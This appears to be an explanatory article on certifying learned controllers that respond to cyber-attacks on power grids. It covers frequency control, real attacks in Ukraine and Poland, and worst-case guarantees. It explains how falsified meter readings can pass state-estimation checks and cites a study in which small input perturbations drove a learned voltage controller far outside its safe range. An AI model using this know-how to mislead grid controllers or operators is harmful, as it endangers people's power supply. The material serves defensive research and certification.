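# Certifying learned controllers that respond to cyber-attacks on power grids

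## How a grid is kept running and how attackers disturb it

An electricity grid connects power stations, wind and solar farms, batteries and customers through a network of lines, and it works only while the power going in matches the power coming out. Automatic controllers maintain this balance, and protective devices disconnect equipment when the controllers fail to do so. Engineers designed both by hand to handle equipment failures and storms. Attackers can now also disturb a grid through its computers, and some researchers propose to counter them with learned controllers. A learned controller acts according to a rule, usually a neural network, that comes from training on data or simulation. An attack responder is a learned controller meant to limit the effect of a cyber-attack while the attack is under way.

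An attack responder has seconds to act, and it may cut off customers or shut down generators without human approval. Before installing one, an operator would want a certificate, which is a checkable argument that a stated requirement, such as keeping frequency within a band, holds for every case in a stated set of conditions. Under attack, those conditions include anything the attacker can do. Specifying either the requirement or the conditions takes some knowledge of how power systems work and how people have attacked them.

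### Balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so when demand rises, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning parts of the generators. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, treats each interconnected grid as a single large machine. Its generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If customers draw more than the generators supply, the machine slows and frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the machine speeds up and frequency rises. In steady conditions, frequency is the same everywhere on the grid, so a meter at any socket shows whether the whole system has too little power or too much.

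How fast the level moves depends on inertia, the energy stored in the rotating masses. Textbooks express it as a constant H, the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the system's full rated power. Just after a sudden imbalance, frequency changes at a rate of

(60 Hz × imbalance as a share of rated power) ÷ (2 × H).

If the inertia constant H is 4 seconds and a grid suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, its frequency drops by 0.75 Hz per second until something corrects the imbalance. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and have no rotating mass tied to the grid. They can imitate inertia through sensing and control, though NERC says they do so "to varying degrees of success". When a grid has less inertia, its frequency falls faster after the same shock, which leaves less time for defences to act.

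When frequency falls, motors slow down with it and draw less power. Each generator's governor, which works much like a car's cruise control, senses the lower speed and admits more steam, water or fuel. In NERC's example, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the western grid lost a large generator. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. The control room does that over the next one to ten minutes by sending generators new output targets. Operators then rebuild their reserves.

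### Voltage and line limits

Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place, and operators control it with nearby equipment such as capacitors, adjustable transformers and the voltage regulators on generators. Voltage that is too high damages equipment. When it is too low, motors stall, and in the worst case the voltage of a whole area collapses. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), the operating rules of the Texas grid, give a guideline of 95 to 105 per cent of the nominal value in normal operation and 90 to 110 per cent after a piece of equipment has failed. For a 345-kilovolt line, the normal range is 327.75 to 362.25 kilovolts.

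Current heats a power line, which limits how much the line can carry. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line disconnects, its share moves immediately to the others, and if that overloads a neighbouring line and disconnects it too, the failure can spread. ERCOT must keep flows within the lines' ratings and ensure that losing any single credible element would not break up the grid, collapse the voltage or, with some exceptions, cut off customers' power. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, and they designed it for accidents rather than attacks.

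### The chain from sensor to breaker

A measurement passes through a chain of devices before it leads to an action, and an attacker might reach any of them. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, published in January 2026, describes this chain at a typical wind or solar farm. The farm feeds the grid through a substation, which is usually unstaffed. A remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer in the substation, supervises the equipment and exchanges data and commands with the distribution company over a cable or a mobile link. Protection relays in the same substation measure current and voltage locally and can open a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects a line or machine, without a command from the control room.

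The control room's end of the link is a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which typically collects readings every two to six seconds. Software for automatic generation control then works out how far its area is from balance. The result, the area control error, is in simplified form

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − 60 Hz),

where B, a negative number, is the area's agreed obligation to support frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. NERC works an example. An area has agreed to import 300 MW, its meters show 310 MW coming in, frequency is 60.01 Hz and B is −50. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. The software sends targets to that effect to the power stations that provide this service, and the cycle starts again. A grid battery can take part in the same way, with a target for charging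 or discharging, and can meet it much faster than a steam turbine.

### Automatic protection

If frequency keeps moving despite all this, fixed protection takes over. Relays disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls below a threshold, which engineers call load shedding. In a filing on its standard for such schemes, NERC says they are meant to stop a decline in frequency and help it recover. Other relays disconnect, or "trip", generators when frequency goes so high or low that it could damage them. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, list representative thresholds for a 60 Hz system, which they use in their simulations.

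| Frequency | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 61.8 Hz or more | trip all generation | none |
| 61.6 Hz | trip all generation | 30 seconds |
| 60.6 Hz | trip all generation | 9 minutes |
| 59.4 Hz | trip all generation | 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | shed 5% of load | none |
| 58.9 Hz | shed 15% of load | none |
| 58.4 Hz | trip all generation | 30 seconds |
| 58.3 Hz | shed 25% of load | none |
| 58.0 Hz | trip all generation | 2 seconds |
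| 57.5 Hz | trip all generation | none |

Load shedding has to work before the generators reach their limits, because a generator that trips on low frequency worsens the shortage that lowered the frequency.

The frequencies and times in the generator rows also appear for Texas in NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators*, but there they mark only the earliest moment at which a generator's protection may disconnect it. Under the standard, the area beyond the boundary is not a "must trip" zone, and owners need not install such protection at all. Real generators would therefore disconnect at different times, and some would stay connected. The limits also vary by region, with an immediate trip allowed at 57.8 Hz on the eastern grid but only at 57.0 Hz on the western grid. In most of North America, a generator must also stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds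 when voltage falls below 45 per cent of nominal and for at least 3 seconds when it is below 90 per cent.

Load-shedding schemes also change over time. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes Texas's move from three stages to five, each shedding a further 5 per cent of load after a delay of at least a tenth of a second.

### Four kinds of attack

Sorting attacks by their effect on the grid is more useful here than sorting them by how the intruder got in, because a controller can only respond to the effect.

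False data injection changes the measurements that operators or controllers rely on. Suppose that in NERC's example above, a false reading shows 280 MW flowing in when the true figure is 310 MW. Every device works as designed, but the area control error comes out at +25 MW, and the software lowers generation by 25 MW in an area that needed 5 MW more. Control rooms check readings against one another and against a model of the grid, but Maiti and Dey cite simulations in which falsified flow readings passed such checks and drove the grid out of its safe range.

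In a load-altering attack, the attacker switches many customers' heaters, air conditioners or other heavy appliances on or off together, so demand jumps or drops without any intrusion into the utility's equipment. Researchers disagree about how many appliances this takes. As Maiti and Dey recount the dispute, one group claimed that a 1 per cent rise in demand could black out the Polish grid. Critics replied that the models behind such claims left out protection and control schemes, and that an attacker would need an enormous number of devices to overcome them. A later group included the protection and found that far fewer devices suffice if they sit at the grid's weak points. The answer matters for certification because it determines how large a jump in demand a controller has to withstand. Single sites can now produce a jump too. ERCOT requires new large computing facilities to stay connected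 through ordinary frequency disturbances, and asks that they keep their consumption within 10 per cent of its earlier level while they do.

Attackers who seize breakers can cut off customers directly, or disconnect lines and generators so that the remaining equipment has to make up for the loss. They can also make power swing back and forth across the grid by opening and closing breakers in sequence. The defender loses control of the seized breakers, and Maiti and Dey assume that their attack responder cannot use them.

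Attackers who seize generators or batteries change supply directly, by shutting a unit down or moving its output away from what the control room asked for. Batteries are harder to handle because they can switch between charging and discharging. A 100 MW battery that goes from full charging to full discharging shifts the balance by 200 MW in a fraction of a second.

### Attacks on working grids

The first well-known cases occurred in Ukraine. In December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three regional distribution companies and left roughly 225,000 customers without power for several hours, until staff restored it by hand. A year later, malicious software opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour. Maiti and Dey describe the 2015 attack as load-altering, but its effect was to seize control of breakers.

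The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 hit more sites but had less effect on supply. CERT Polska lists the targets, attacked during a spell of frost and snowstorms, as at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat-and-power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled remote terminal units and communication equipment, and in two cases protection relays. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the Polish system, and analyses indicated that losing all 30 sites would not have threatened it at that time either. At the heat-and-power plant, the attackers tried to destroy the data on the company's computers. Security software stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines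 where it had already begun.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* later reported an attack on a second heat-and-power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped industrial controllers, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system and halted the joint production of heat and electricity. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, so the outage was short and customers kept both heat and power. Maintenance was under way that day, and the stoppage was at first blamed on a contractor's mistake. An attack and an accident can look alike when a response is needed, and an attack responder would have less time to tell them apart. The intruders had entered by way of a wind farm, through a mobile network that the distribution company ran for its connected sites, so a breach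 at one owner's site exposed another owner's plant.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a notice published with the analysis in August, calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyber-attack on Poland's energy sector. The attackers' identity is less clear. CERT Polska found that their infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a group Cisco calls Static Tundra, while press accounts have named Sandworm, the Russian-backed group that has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's grid.

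Attacks elsewhere have so far done less damage. A small British generator was out of action for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. In March, McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. A senior energy official told him that intruders had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting.

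In Maiti and Dey's survey, the evidence for attacks that steer a grid with false readings or switch large numbers of customers' appliances on or off comes from simulations. The attacks in Ukraine and Poland used neither method.

### Why fixed protection can respond badly

If frequency falls below 59.3 Hz, a relay with that fixed threshold disconnects its block of customers, whether a power station has failed or an attacker has switched on ten thousand air conditioners. This response is sound after a failure, because the power station will not come back a few seconds later and create a surplus of power. But an attacker can wait until the relays have disconnected customers and then switch the air conditioners off, turning the shortage into a surplus. The thresholds are in published rules, so anyone planning an attack can read them.

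Maiti and Dey add that the fixed schemes act only after set delays and can take only coarse actions, such as disconnecting a preset amount of load or all generation. In their simulation of a 39-junction grid modelled on New England, falsified flow readings push frequency above 60.5 Hz, the top of the safe band, within one second. The conventional scheme trips all generation at 2.5 seconds, too late to stop frequency passing 62 Hz, the level at which Maiti and Dey expect damage to customers' equipment. In a second run, their attack responder trips 15 per cent of generation at 1.1 seconds, and frequency returns to the safe band.

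The contrast is large partly because the set-up favours the new scheme. The conventional scheme in the simulation trips every generator together, which no rule requires, so it is cruder than the protection on a real grid (see the caution about the table). The frequency also rises oddly fast. By the inertia formula above, a rise of half a hertz in one second takes a sudden surplus of nearly 7 per cent at an H of 4 seconds, but the attack works through generation control that, according to the paper, updates every six to ten seconds. The example shows that a small early action can achieve as much as a large late one, but it is weaker evidence of how a real grid would fare.

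Researchers disagree about load-altering attacks, and some hold that existing relays can contain them. Load shedding by these relays cuts power to some customers, but it may save the rest of the grid, and an engineer can tell from a short table what it will do.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of values, here perhaps the frequency at each generator and the flow on each line, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes output = f(W × input + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is a simple nonlinear function applied to each result. A common choice is f(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer gives the actions, for instance how much load to disconnect at each place. Without f, the whole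 network would reduce to a single linear rule. The nonlinearity lets it fit very complicated rules, but no single weight then corresponds to anything like "shed 5 per cent at 59.3 Hz", so an engineer cannot check the rule by reading it.

Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, observes the state of a simulated grid, takes an action and receives a score, called the reward. Maiti and Dey lower the score when frequency strays from 60 Hz or line flows depart from their usual values. Over many simulated attacks, training shifts the weights towards actions that led to higher total scores. This has to happen in simulation because mistakes on a real grid could cause blackouts. The agent therefore learns from the simulator's version of the grid and the attacks its designers thought to include. An agent with a high average score can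 still do something disastrous in a rare case.

Testing of the responder just described has also stayed close to simulation. Maiti and Dey ran it on standard research models with 14, 37 and 39 junctions, whereas a national grid has thousands. They went beyond ordinary software by using a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which a real-time simulator played the part of the grid while the responder ran on a separate graphics processor. This shows that the responder can keep pace with a simulated grid, but leaves open whether any utility has yet let such a controller operate real breakers. In Poland, plant operators and ordinary security software limited the damage.

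## Why deliberate attacks need a different guarantee from random faults

The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component, and it is the closest thing grid operators already have to a certificate. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), written at the French grid operator RTE, credits the rule with the success of power systems. Operators apply it by simulating the grid under the forecast for the coming hours, removing one component at a time, such as a line or power station, and checking whether anything overloads. If a loss would cause an overload, they rearrange the grid beforehand.

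That procedure is a worst-case check over a short list of cases. It doesn't use probabilities itself, but engineers use probability to justify keeping the list short. If two lines fail independently and each is out for one hour in a thousand, both are out together for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. Guarding against every such pair would require a lot of spare capacity all year. A stronger rule, called N-k, requires a grid to survive the loss of any k components at once. In practice, engineers plan for multiple losses mostly where they know of a common cause, such as two circuits on the same towers.

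Britain's list is part of a national standard, which defines a set of "secured events" and limits what each may do to the grid, such as how far frequency may fall, according to the energy regulator Ofgem (2026). If one of these events would break a limit, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must change how it is running the grid before the event happens. NESO also assesses frequency risks in a regular report. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) traces that report to the aftermath of a frequency event on 9 August 2019 that affected more than a million customers. Even unintended failures can be far from independent. In the 2019 event, lightning struck a line, and an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired station dropped out almost together.

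The report relies on estimates of how likely each loss is. The independent review behind Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* found the general approach sound, but criticised the lack of detailed validation for its simulations, probability estimates and cost appraisals. NESO has defended its frequency model, saying that it rests on established theory and that its control room uses the same functions. The model's inputs are "credible contingencies", the failures that engineers consider likely enough to plan for.

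### What changes when someone chooses the failures

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that N-1 practice treats failures as random and independent, while attacks are neither. In the paper's model, an attacker who knows the operating plan cuts the output of chosen generators by at most K in total. The attacker keeps control of those generators undetected and changes targets as the state of the grid changes.

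A deliberate attacker picks the most harmful combination of faults rather than a random one. After losing one line, operators normally have time to rearrange the grid before another fails, but an attacker can open the next line within the same second or wait for a winter evening when the grid has little spare capacity. Attackers can also falsify the measurements operators would use to detect the attack.

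Unlike random faults, attackers can deliberately repeat the damage and adapt to defenses. A storm-damaged line usually stays repaired once a crew has fixed it, but an attacker who still has access can open the same breaker again. Strengthening one substation against flooding doesn't make another more likely to flood, but an attacker who finds one substation protected may well look for another.

### A blackout that chance almost never finds

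Suppose a grid has 200 lines, each out of service in a given hour with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The grid can lose any one or two lines without a blackout, so it passes both N-1 and N-2, but there is exactly one set of three lines whose combined loss causes a blackout. The probability that all three are out by chance in a given hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about once in 114,000 years. An attacker who can find and open those three lines causes a blackout every time.

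Random testing would probably miss the problem. There are 200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6 = 1,313,400 sets of three, so 1,000 tests on randomly chosen sets have about a 0.08 per cent chance of including the dangerous one. Most likely, all 1,000 tests would pass. That result would put an upper limit on how common failures could be, but it would not rule out a rare one.

The figure of 114,000 years also depends heavily on the assumption that the lines fail independently. If the three lines cross the same valley and an ice storm brings all of them down once in 50 years, the true rate of losing all three is more than 2,000 times higher than that figure implies. Planners can add the ice storm to their list and take its frequency from weather records. An attacker is a common cause of failure for every set of lines within reach, and planners have no comparable record for estimating how often attacks will occur.

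### Two guarantees side by side

Let L(π, s) be the loss, here the unserved energy, when controller π faces situation s. A guarantee against random faults limits the average of this loss over a probability distribution P, while a guarantee against attacks limits its maximum over the set A of everything the attacker is assumed able to do. The last row of the table applies both guarantees to the 200-line grid, assuming the blackout leaves 20,000 MWh unserved.

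| | Random faults | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | average of L(π, s) over s drawn from P ≤ ε | maximum of L(π, a) over all a in A ≤ ℓ |
| What the certifier must know | how often each fault occurs | what the attacker can do |
| The 200-line grid | 0.175 MWh a year | 20,000 MWh per attack, if A allows any three lines |

If the attack set allows attacks on only two lines, the maximum in this example falls to zero. A worst-case figure therefore means little without a specified attack set, and assuming a weak enough attacker can make almost any grid look safe.

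A limit on the worst-case loss also limits the average loss over any faults inside the attack set, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. But a limit of ε on the average loss still allows a loss as large as ε ÷ p in a case with probability p, and when p is one in a billion, that bound is too high to be useful.

Researchers who train controllers face the same choice when they design a score. Omnes and colleagues simulate the loss of each line at every step and give 1 if nothing overloads and 0 otherwise. They could have added up these results with equal weight or kept only the lowest. They compromised by putting 95 per cent of the weight on the worst fifth of the lines, so that they could still compare controllers that all have some weak point. This is sensible for ranking controllers, but a good score is not a worst-case guarantee.

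### Searching for the worst combination

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. At one second per simulation, the sets of three in the 200-line grid take 15 days, the sets of four about two years and the sets of five about 80 years, all for a single pattern of demand. Researchers therefore set up the search as a game in which the attacker moves first and the grid operator responds. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write it as

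max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ].

Here x is an attack plan, a list of zeros and ones that marks the components under attack, and X is the set of all plans the attacker can carry out. The operator's response y covers generator outputs, line flows and load shedding, and Y(x) is the set of responses still available after the attack. The cost c·y includes a heavy penalty for unmet demand. The inner part finds the operator's best response to a given attack, and the outer part finds the attack that maximizes the cost of that response.

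This formula assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the grid. Brown and colleagues call the assumption strong but prudent, since an attacker who knows less can do no more damage. They report from their own exercises that public sources often contain everything needed to plan a devastating attack. They warn against ranking assets to decide which to protect, because the best set of five to defend and the best set of six may share no assets.

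*Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004), by several of the same researchers, had already used this approach to look for physical attacks on power grids. Their program starts from normal operation and estimates each component's value from the power that flows through it. It picks the most valuable set that the attacker has enough effort to attack, works out the operator's best response, updates the estimates and looks for a set it has not tried before. On a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand, the attacker had six units of effort, with a line requiring one, a transformer two and a substation three. Two of the best plans cut off 44 and 48 per cent of demand.

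The plan that cut off more power did less harm because it hit only lines, which Salmeron and colleagues assume take 72 hours to repair, while the other plan destroyed transformers that take 768 hours to replace. When they made the program count unserved energy until the last repair, it found a plan worse than either, which left 557,712 MWh unserved. They then treated the two substations in that plan as invulnerable. The most damaging remaining attack hit two other junctions and left 272,160 MWh unserved, so protecting the right two places roughly halved the damage, even though the attacker could choose new targets.

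Those figures are the worst that the program found, but worse may exist because the 2004 method is a heuristic. It searches promising places, with no general proof that it has missed nothing. The attacks it finds are solid evidence of weakness, but a failure to find one would not support a certificate. In a follow-up, *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (2009), Salmeron, Wood and Baldick developed a method that identifies the most damaging set on large grids, provided that one assumption holds. They checked that assumption empirically.

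In *The N-K Problem in Power Grids*, Bienstock and Verma (2009) asked how few lines an attacker must remove so that no response can keep supply above a chosen share of demand. The operator in their model can shed load, change the output of generators and choose which generators to run.

1. Find the smallest attack that has not yet been ruled out.
2. Look for a response that keeps enough supply after that attack.
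3. If such a response exists, use it to rule out this attack and others that it would also defeat, then return to step 1. If none exists, stop.

The search rules out only attacks that fail, so it cannot skip the smallest successful one. When it stops, it has found that attack and shown that nothing smaller works, apart from borderline cases, which Bienstock and Verma decide in the operator's favour. They obtained these results on a test grid with 118 junctions, 186 lines and 17 generators.

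| Share of demand the operator must keep supplied | Fewest lines an attacker must remove |
|---|---|
| 92% | 2 at most |
| 90% | 3 |
| 88% | 3 |
| 84% | 4 |
| 80% | more than 4 |

This grid has over a million sets of three lines, and the search took less than nine minutes to show that none of them pushes supply below 84 per cent. But the search does not scale easily. On a network with 204 lines, it took 2.6 days to show that no four lines could push supply below 82 per cent. Bienstock and Verma chose line capacities that made the problems hard to solve, so the table is better evidence about the method than about the strength of real grids.

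They found a small example in which removing one particular line defeats the operator, but removing any pair of lines does not. With that line gone, the remaining generators cannot deliver their minimum output without breaking a limit. Removing a second line redirects the flows so that they can. Proving that a grid survives every loss of exactly two lines therefore does not prove that it survives every loss of one, so an N-k requirement has to cover k or fewer losses.

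Both the 2004 and the 2009 searches use simplified, linear power-flow equations that describe the grid after it has settled. They therefore show whether a tolerable state exists after the attack, but not whether frequency stays in bounds during the seconds it takes to get there. Both searches also assume that the operator makes the best possible response. A learned controller can at most equal that response, so its worst loss over the same attacks is at least as large as the value of the game. If the search finds an attack that defeats every response, no controller can withstand it in that model, however it is trained. A good response exists if the search finds no such attack, but that doesn't show that the controller would choose it.

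### False readings that pass the error check

These searches also assume that the operator knows the grid's true state. Control rooms estimate that state from more readings than they need and use the extra ones to catch errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the usual check can miss deliberately falsified readings.

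In the simplified model, the readings z depend on the state x through

z = Hx + e,

where H is a matrix that describes the grid and e is measurement error. The control room computes the estimate that fits best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W holds those weights. It then takes the residual z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those that the estimate implies, and raises an alarm if its size exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ so that ordinary meter noise seldom triggers it.

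Now suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state. This is the pattern of readings that a real change c would have produced. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives a new estimate of x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

It has not changed at all, so no choice of threshold would help.

At a junction with three equally accurate meters, two read flows of 100 and 50 MW on separate lines, and the third reads their total as 151 MW. The mismatch is 1 MW, and the residual is about 0.6. If the first meter breaks and reads 130 MW, the mismatch grows to 29 MW and the residual to nearly 17, which is easy to detect. But if an attacker raises the first reading and the total by 30 MW each, the mismatch stays at 1 MW, and the control room overestimates both flows by about 30 MW. The check works well against random faults because two meters are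 unlikely to break in exactly matching ways.

In simulations of a 300-junction test grid, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to control only 10 of the 1,122 meters to plant a chosen error in one part of the estimate. They acknowledge that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with every maintenance job, and must alter meters that are often in protected places. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. On large grids, the simplified equations become inaccurate, which may limit the attack's effect.

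These obstacles protect an attack responder less than they protect a control room, because the responder acts within seconds and no experienced operator looks at the readings first. Better software helps only partly, because if enough sensors are corrupted, the true state cannot be recovered from the readings. A fault test that adds random noise to the inputs would almost never produce the matching pattern of false readings.

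### Batteries and Britain's limit on sudden losses

An attack on grid batteries could exceed a limit set with faults in mind. According to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, Britain's grid can lose 1.32 GW suddenly without leaving its statutory frequency limits. The ceiling is higher for rarer events, and Rafael Narezzi, chief executive of the London firm Centrii, puts it at 1.8 GW. If frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays begin to disconnect blocks of customers.

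Britain has about 6.8 GW of batteries in roughly 1,400 units, and Centrii, a vendor, estimates that an attacker who controlled 400 of them could cause a national blackout. Stopping 400 average-sized units would remove 1.9 GW of supply, just above the higher ceiling of 1.8 GW. Switching them to charging would double the shift, so fewer than 200 average units could reach the ceiling. Both figures assume that all the batteries are discharging at full power when the attack begins. Exceeding the ceiling also would not necessarily black out the country. In August 2019, relays cut off about a million customers and the rest of the grid stayed up.

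Centrii's other figures deserve more caution. It puts the number for Texas at 1,500 one-megawatt units, but also extrapolates from a research study to estimate that 11 to 21 units of 2 MW could destabilise a regional grid. Help Net Security points out that Centrii does not reconcile the two. The firm also gives a 92.1 per cent probability of at least one major attack by 2031, based on 10,000 simulation runs with assumed rates of compromise and assumed growth in attackers' skill. No such attack has happened yet, so the percentage mostly reflects those assumptions. This method assigns attacks a frequency, as one would for random faults, but there is little data on which to base it.

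Battery owners often hand over dispatch to trading firms or manufacturers, whose cloud platforms can each direct hundreds of megawatts across many sites. Four hundred batteries will not fail together by chance, but an attacker who compromised one platform could control a large group of them at once. It would therefore make more sense for certification to set k by counting control platforms rather than batteries.

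Batteries are also among the fastest means of correcting frequency, so an attack on them can cause a power shortage and remove part of the defence against it. N-1 planning normally treats the lost power station and the reserve that replaces it as separate. Similarly, in Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' model, the attacker can take over generators but not the batteries that defend the grid. A guarantee based on that model would not cover an attack on the batteries.

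### Telling an attack from a fault

A responder that could identify a disturbance as deliberate could act differently, for example by holding back load shedding when the attacker is likely to reverse the change. Narezzi told Help Net Security that the frequency record alone would not show whether a disturbance was deliberate. Grid companies pay batteries to go from full charge to full discharge in under a second, and a swing caused by an attacker looks the same.

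He suggests looking at the direction of the response instead. A healthy battery counteracts a frequency deviation, supplying more power when frequency is low. In a deliberate attack, it might worsen the deviation, which engineers call a reverse governor. Operators would look for this behavior at several sites that are linked only by a shared control platform and have no recorded change in their settings. This test seems useful for finding equipment that is doing harm, but it is weaker evidence of intent, because a badly tuned controller can also worsen an oscillation, and an attacker who knows about the test can choose a different pattern.

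Investigators may need far longer to find the cause of a blackout than a responder has to act. Spain's grid collapsed on 28 April 2025 after a 0.63 Hz oscillation, and a panel of 49 experts took until March 2026 to attribute the collapse to oscillations, voltage control and protection rather than a cyber-attack. According to the final report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, key data was missing for the plants that disconnected first.

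Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a grid has 1,000 ordinary disturbances a year and one attack every ten years, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks while misjudging 1 per cent of ordinary disturbances. It would raise about ten false alarms a year, and only one alarm in a hundred would be real. A responder that cut off customers at every alarm would soon do harm. It is safer to require that its action be acceptable whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so that the certificate does not depend on identifying the cause correctly.

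### When protection against faults is enough

Most of this protection helps against both attacks and random faults. Spare lines, reserve generators and crews who can close breakers by hand are useful whatever caused the outage. For example, the Polish grid could have absorbed the loss of all the wind and solar farms that were attacked. Protection against faults also works against an attack if the attack's physical effect is no worse than a fault the grid already withstands, and if the attacker cannot also corrupt the reserves or readings that the response depends on.

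There is some evidence that training controllers against attacks also improves their performance when nobody attacks. Omnes and colleagues compared controllers from two competitions on a simulated grid, one with an opponent that disconnected lines and one without. When there were no attacks, three controllers from the competition with the opponent scored between 64 and 74, while a leading controller from the other competition scored 58. With the opponent present, the three scored between 45 and 61, and the other controller scored 19.

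This is encouraging, but Omnes and colleagues note that they had only one strong controller from the competition without an opponent. The opponent was also mild. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, and it was somewhat more likely to pick heavily loaded lines. This is closer to random faults than to an attacker who studies the defence. One controller that scored well against this opponent was hardly better prepared for the loss of a line than a simple baseline program.

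The two aims sometimes conflict, particularly over cost. Britain has been lowering the minimum inertia that NESO must maintain, because improved fast response makes the old level needlessly expensive for dealing with faults. Ofgem approved a cut from 140 to 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s, a measure of stored energy), and NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed 102. In the consultation in Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, about a third of the fifteen respondents supported adopting the policy, while others questioned NESO's methods.

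According to the inertia formula, a sudden loss of 1.8 GW makes frequency fall at first by 0.32 Hz per second with 140 GVA.s of inertia and by 0.44 Hz per second with 102 GVA.s. If nothing responded, frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 3.7 seconds at the higher inertia and 2.7 seconds at the lower. Batteries and other fast services should respond to an ordinary fault well within 2.7 seconds. But the lost second could matter a good deal if an attacker has taken over some of those batteries.

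## What a certificate must state about keeping the power on

A certificate has to state what the grid must withstand and how well it must serve customers in the meantime, because whether a lost second matters depends on both. The closest published template comes from general work on AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask anyone who claims that a system is safe to provide a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

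For a grid under attack, it helps to split the world model into the grid, the attacker and the conditions when the attack begins. The claim then has five parts, which the table gives for an invented grid not connected to its neighbours.

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model | The equations and equipment limits behind the claim | 60 Hz, 1,000 MW of demand, an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, and 200 MW of batteries run by a learned controller |
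| Attack set | Everything the attacker can do | Switch up to 100 MW of idle appliances on and off at any time, and shift frequency readings by up to 0.05 Hz |
| Starting conditions | The states the grid may be in when the attack begins | Frequency at 60 Hz, batteries supplying at most 150 MW and holding at least 200 MWh |
| Requirement | What must stay true | Frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, and at most 20 MWh unserved in the first hour |
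| Strength of evidence | Proof, statistical bound or test record | Proof for every attack in the set |

### When a part is missing

Without a grid model, we can't determine how fast the controller has to be. By the inertia formula, a jump of 100 MW makes this grid's frequency fall by 0.75 Hz per second, so it leaves the band after two-thirds of a second unless the batteries act. If H is 2 seconds, they have half that time to act. A claim that left out inertia could be true on a winter evening but false on a sunny Sunday, when solar farms have displaced many of the spinning generators.

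The claim means little without an attack set, because the worst loss depends on what the attacker can do, as it did for the 200-line grid. Stating only a figure of 100 MW is still too vague, because an attacker who can switch off 100 MW of customers' load as well as switch on 100 MW can cause twice the swing. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, simulated such attacks on a 36-zone model of the British grid and found that the effect also depends on where the batteries are relative to the attacked load and on delays in carrying out the attack.

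For false readings, the set must specify how far each reading can move and what the attacker knows. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, assumed an attacker who could not see inside the controller but could observe how it responded to its inputs. Changes of at most 5 per cent in the reported demand and renewable output made a trained voltage controller push the grid more than three times as far outside its safe range as a conventional controller did. A 5 per cent limit can be judged strict or loose only once someone has worked out its effect on the grid.

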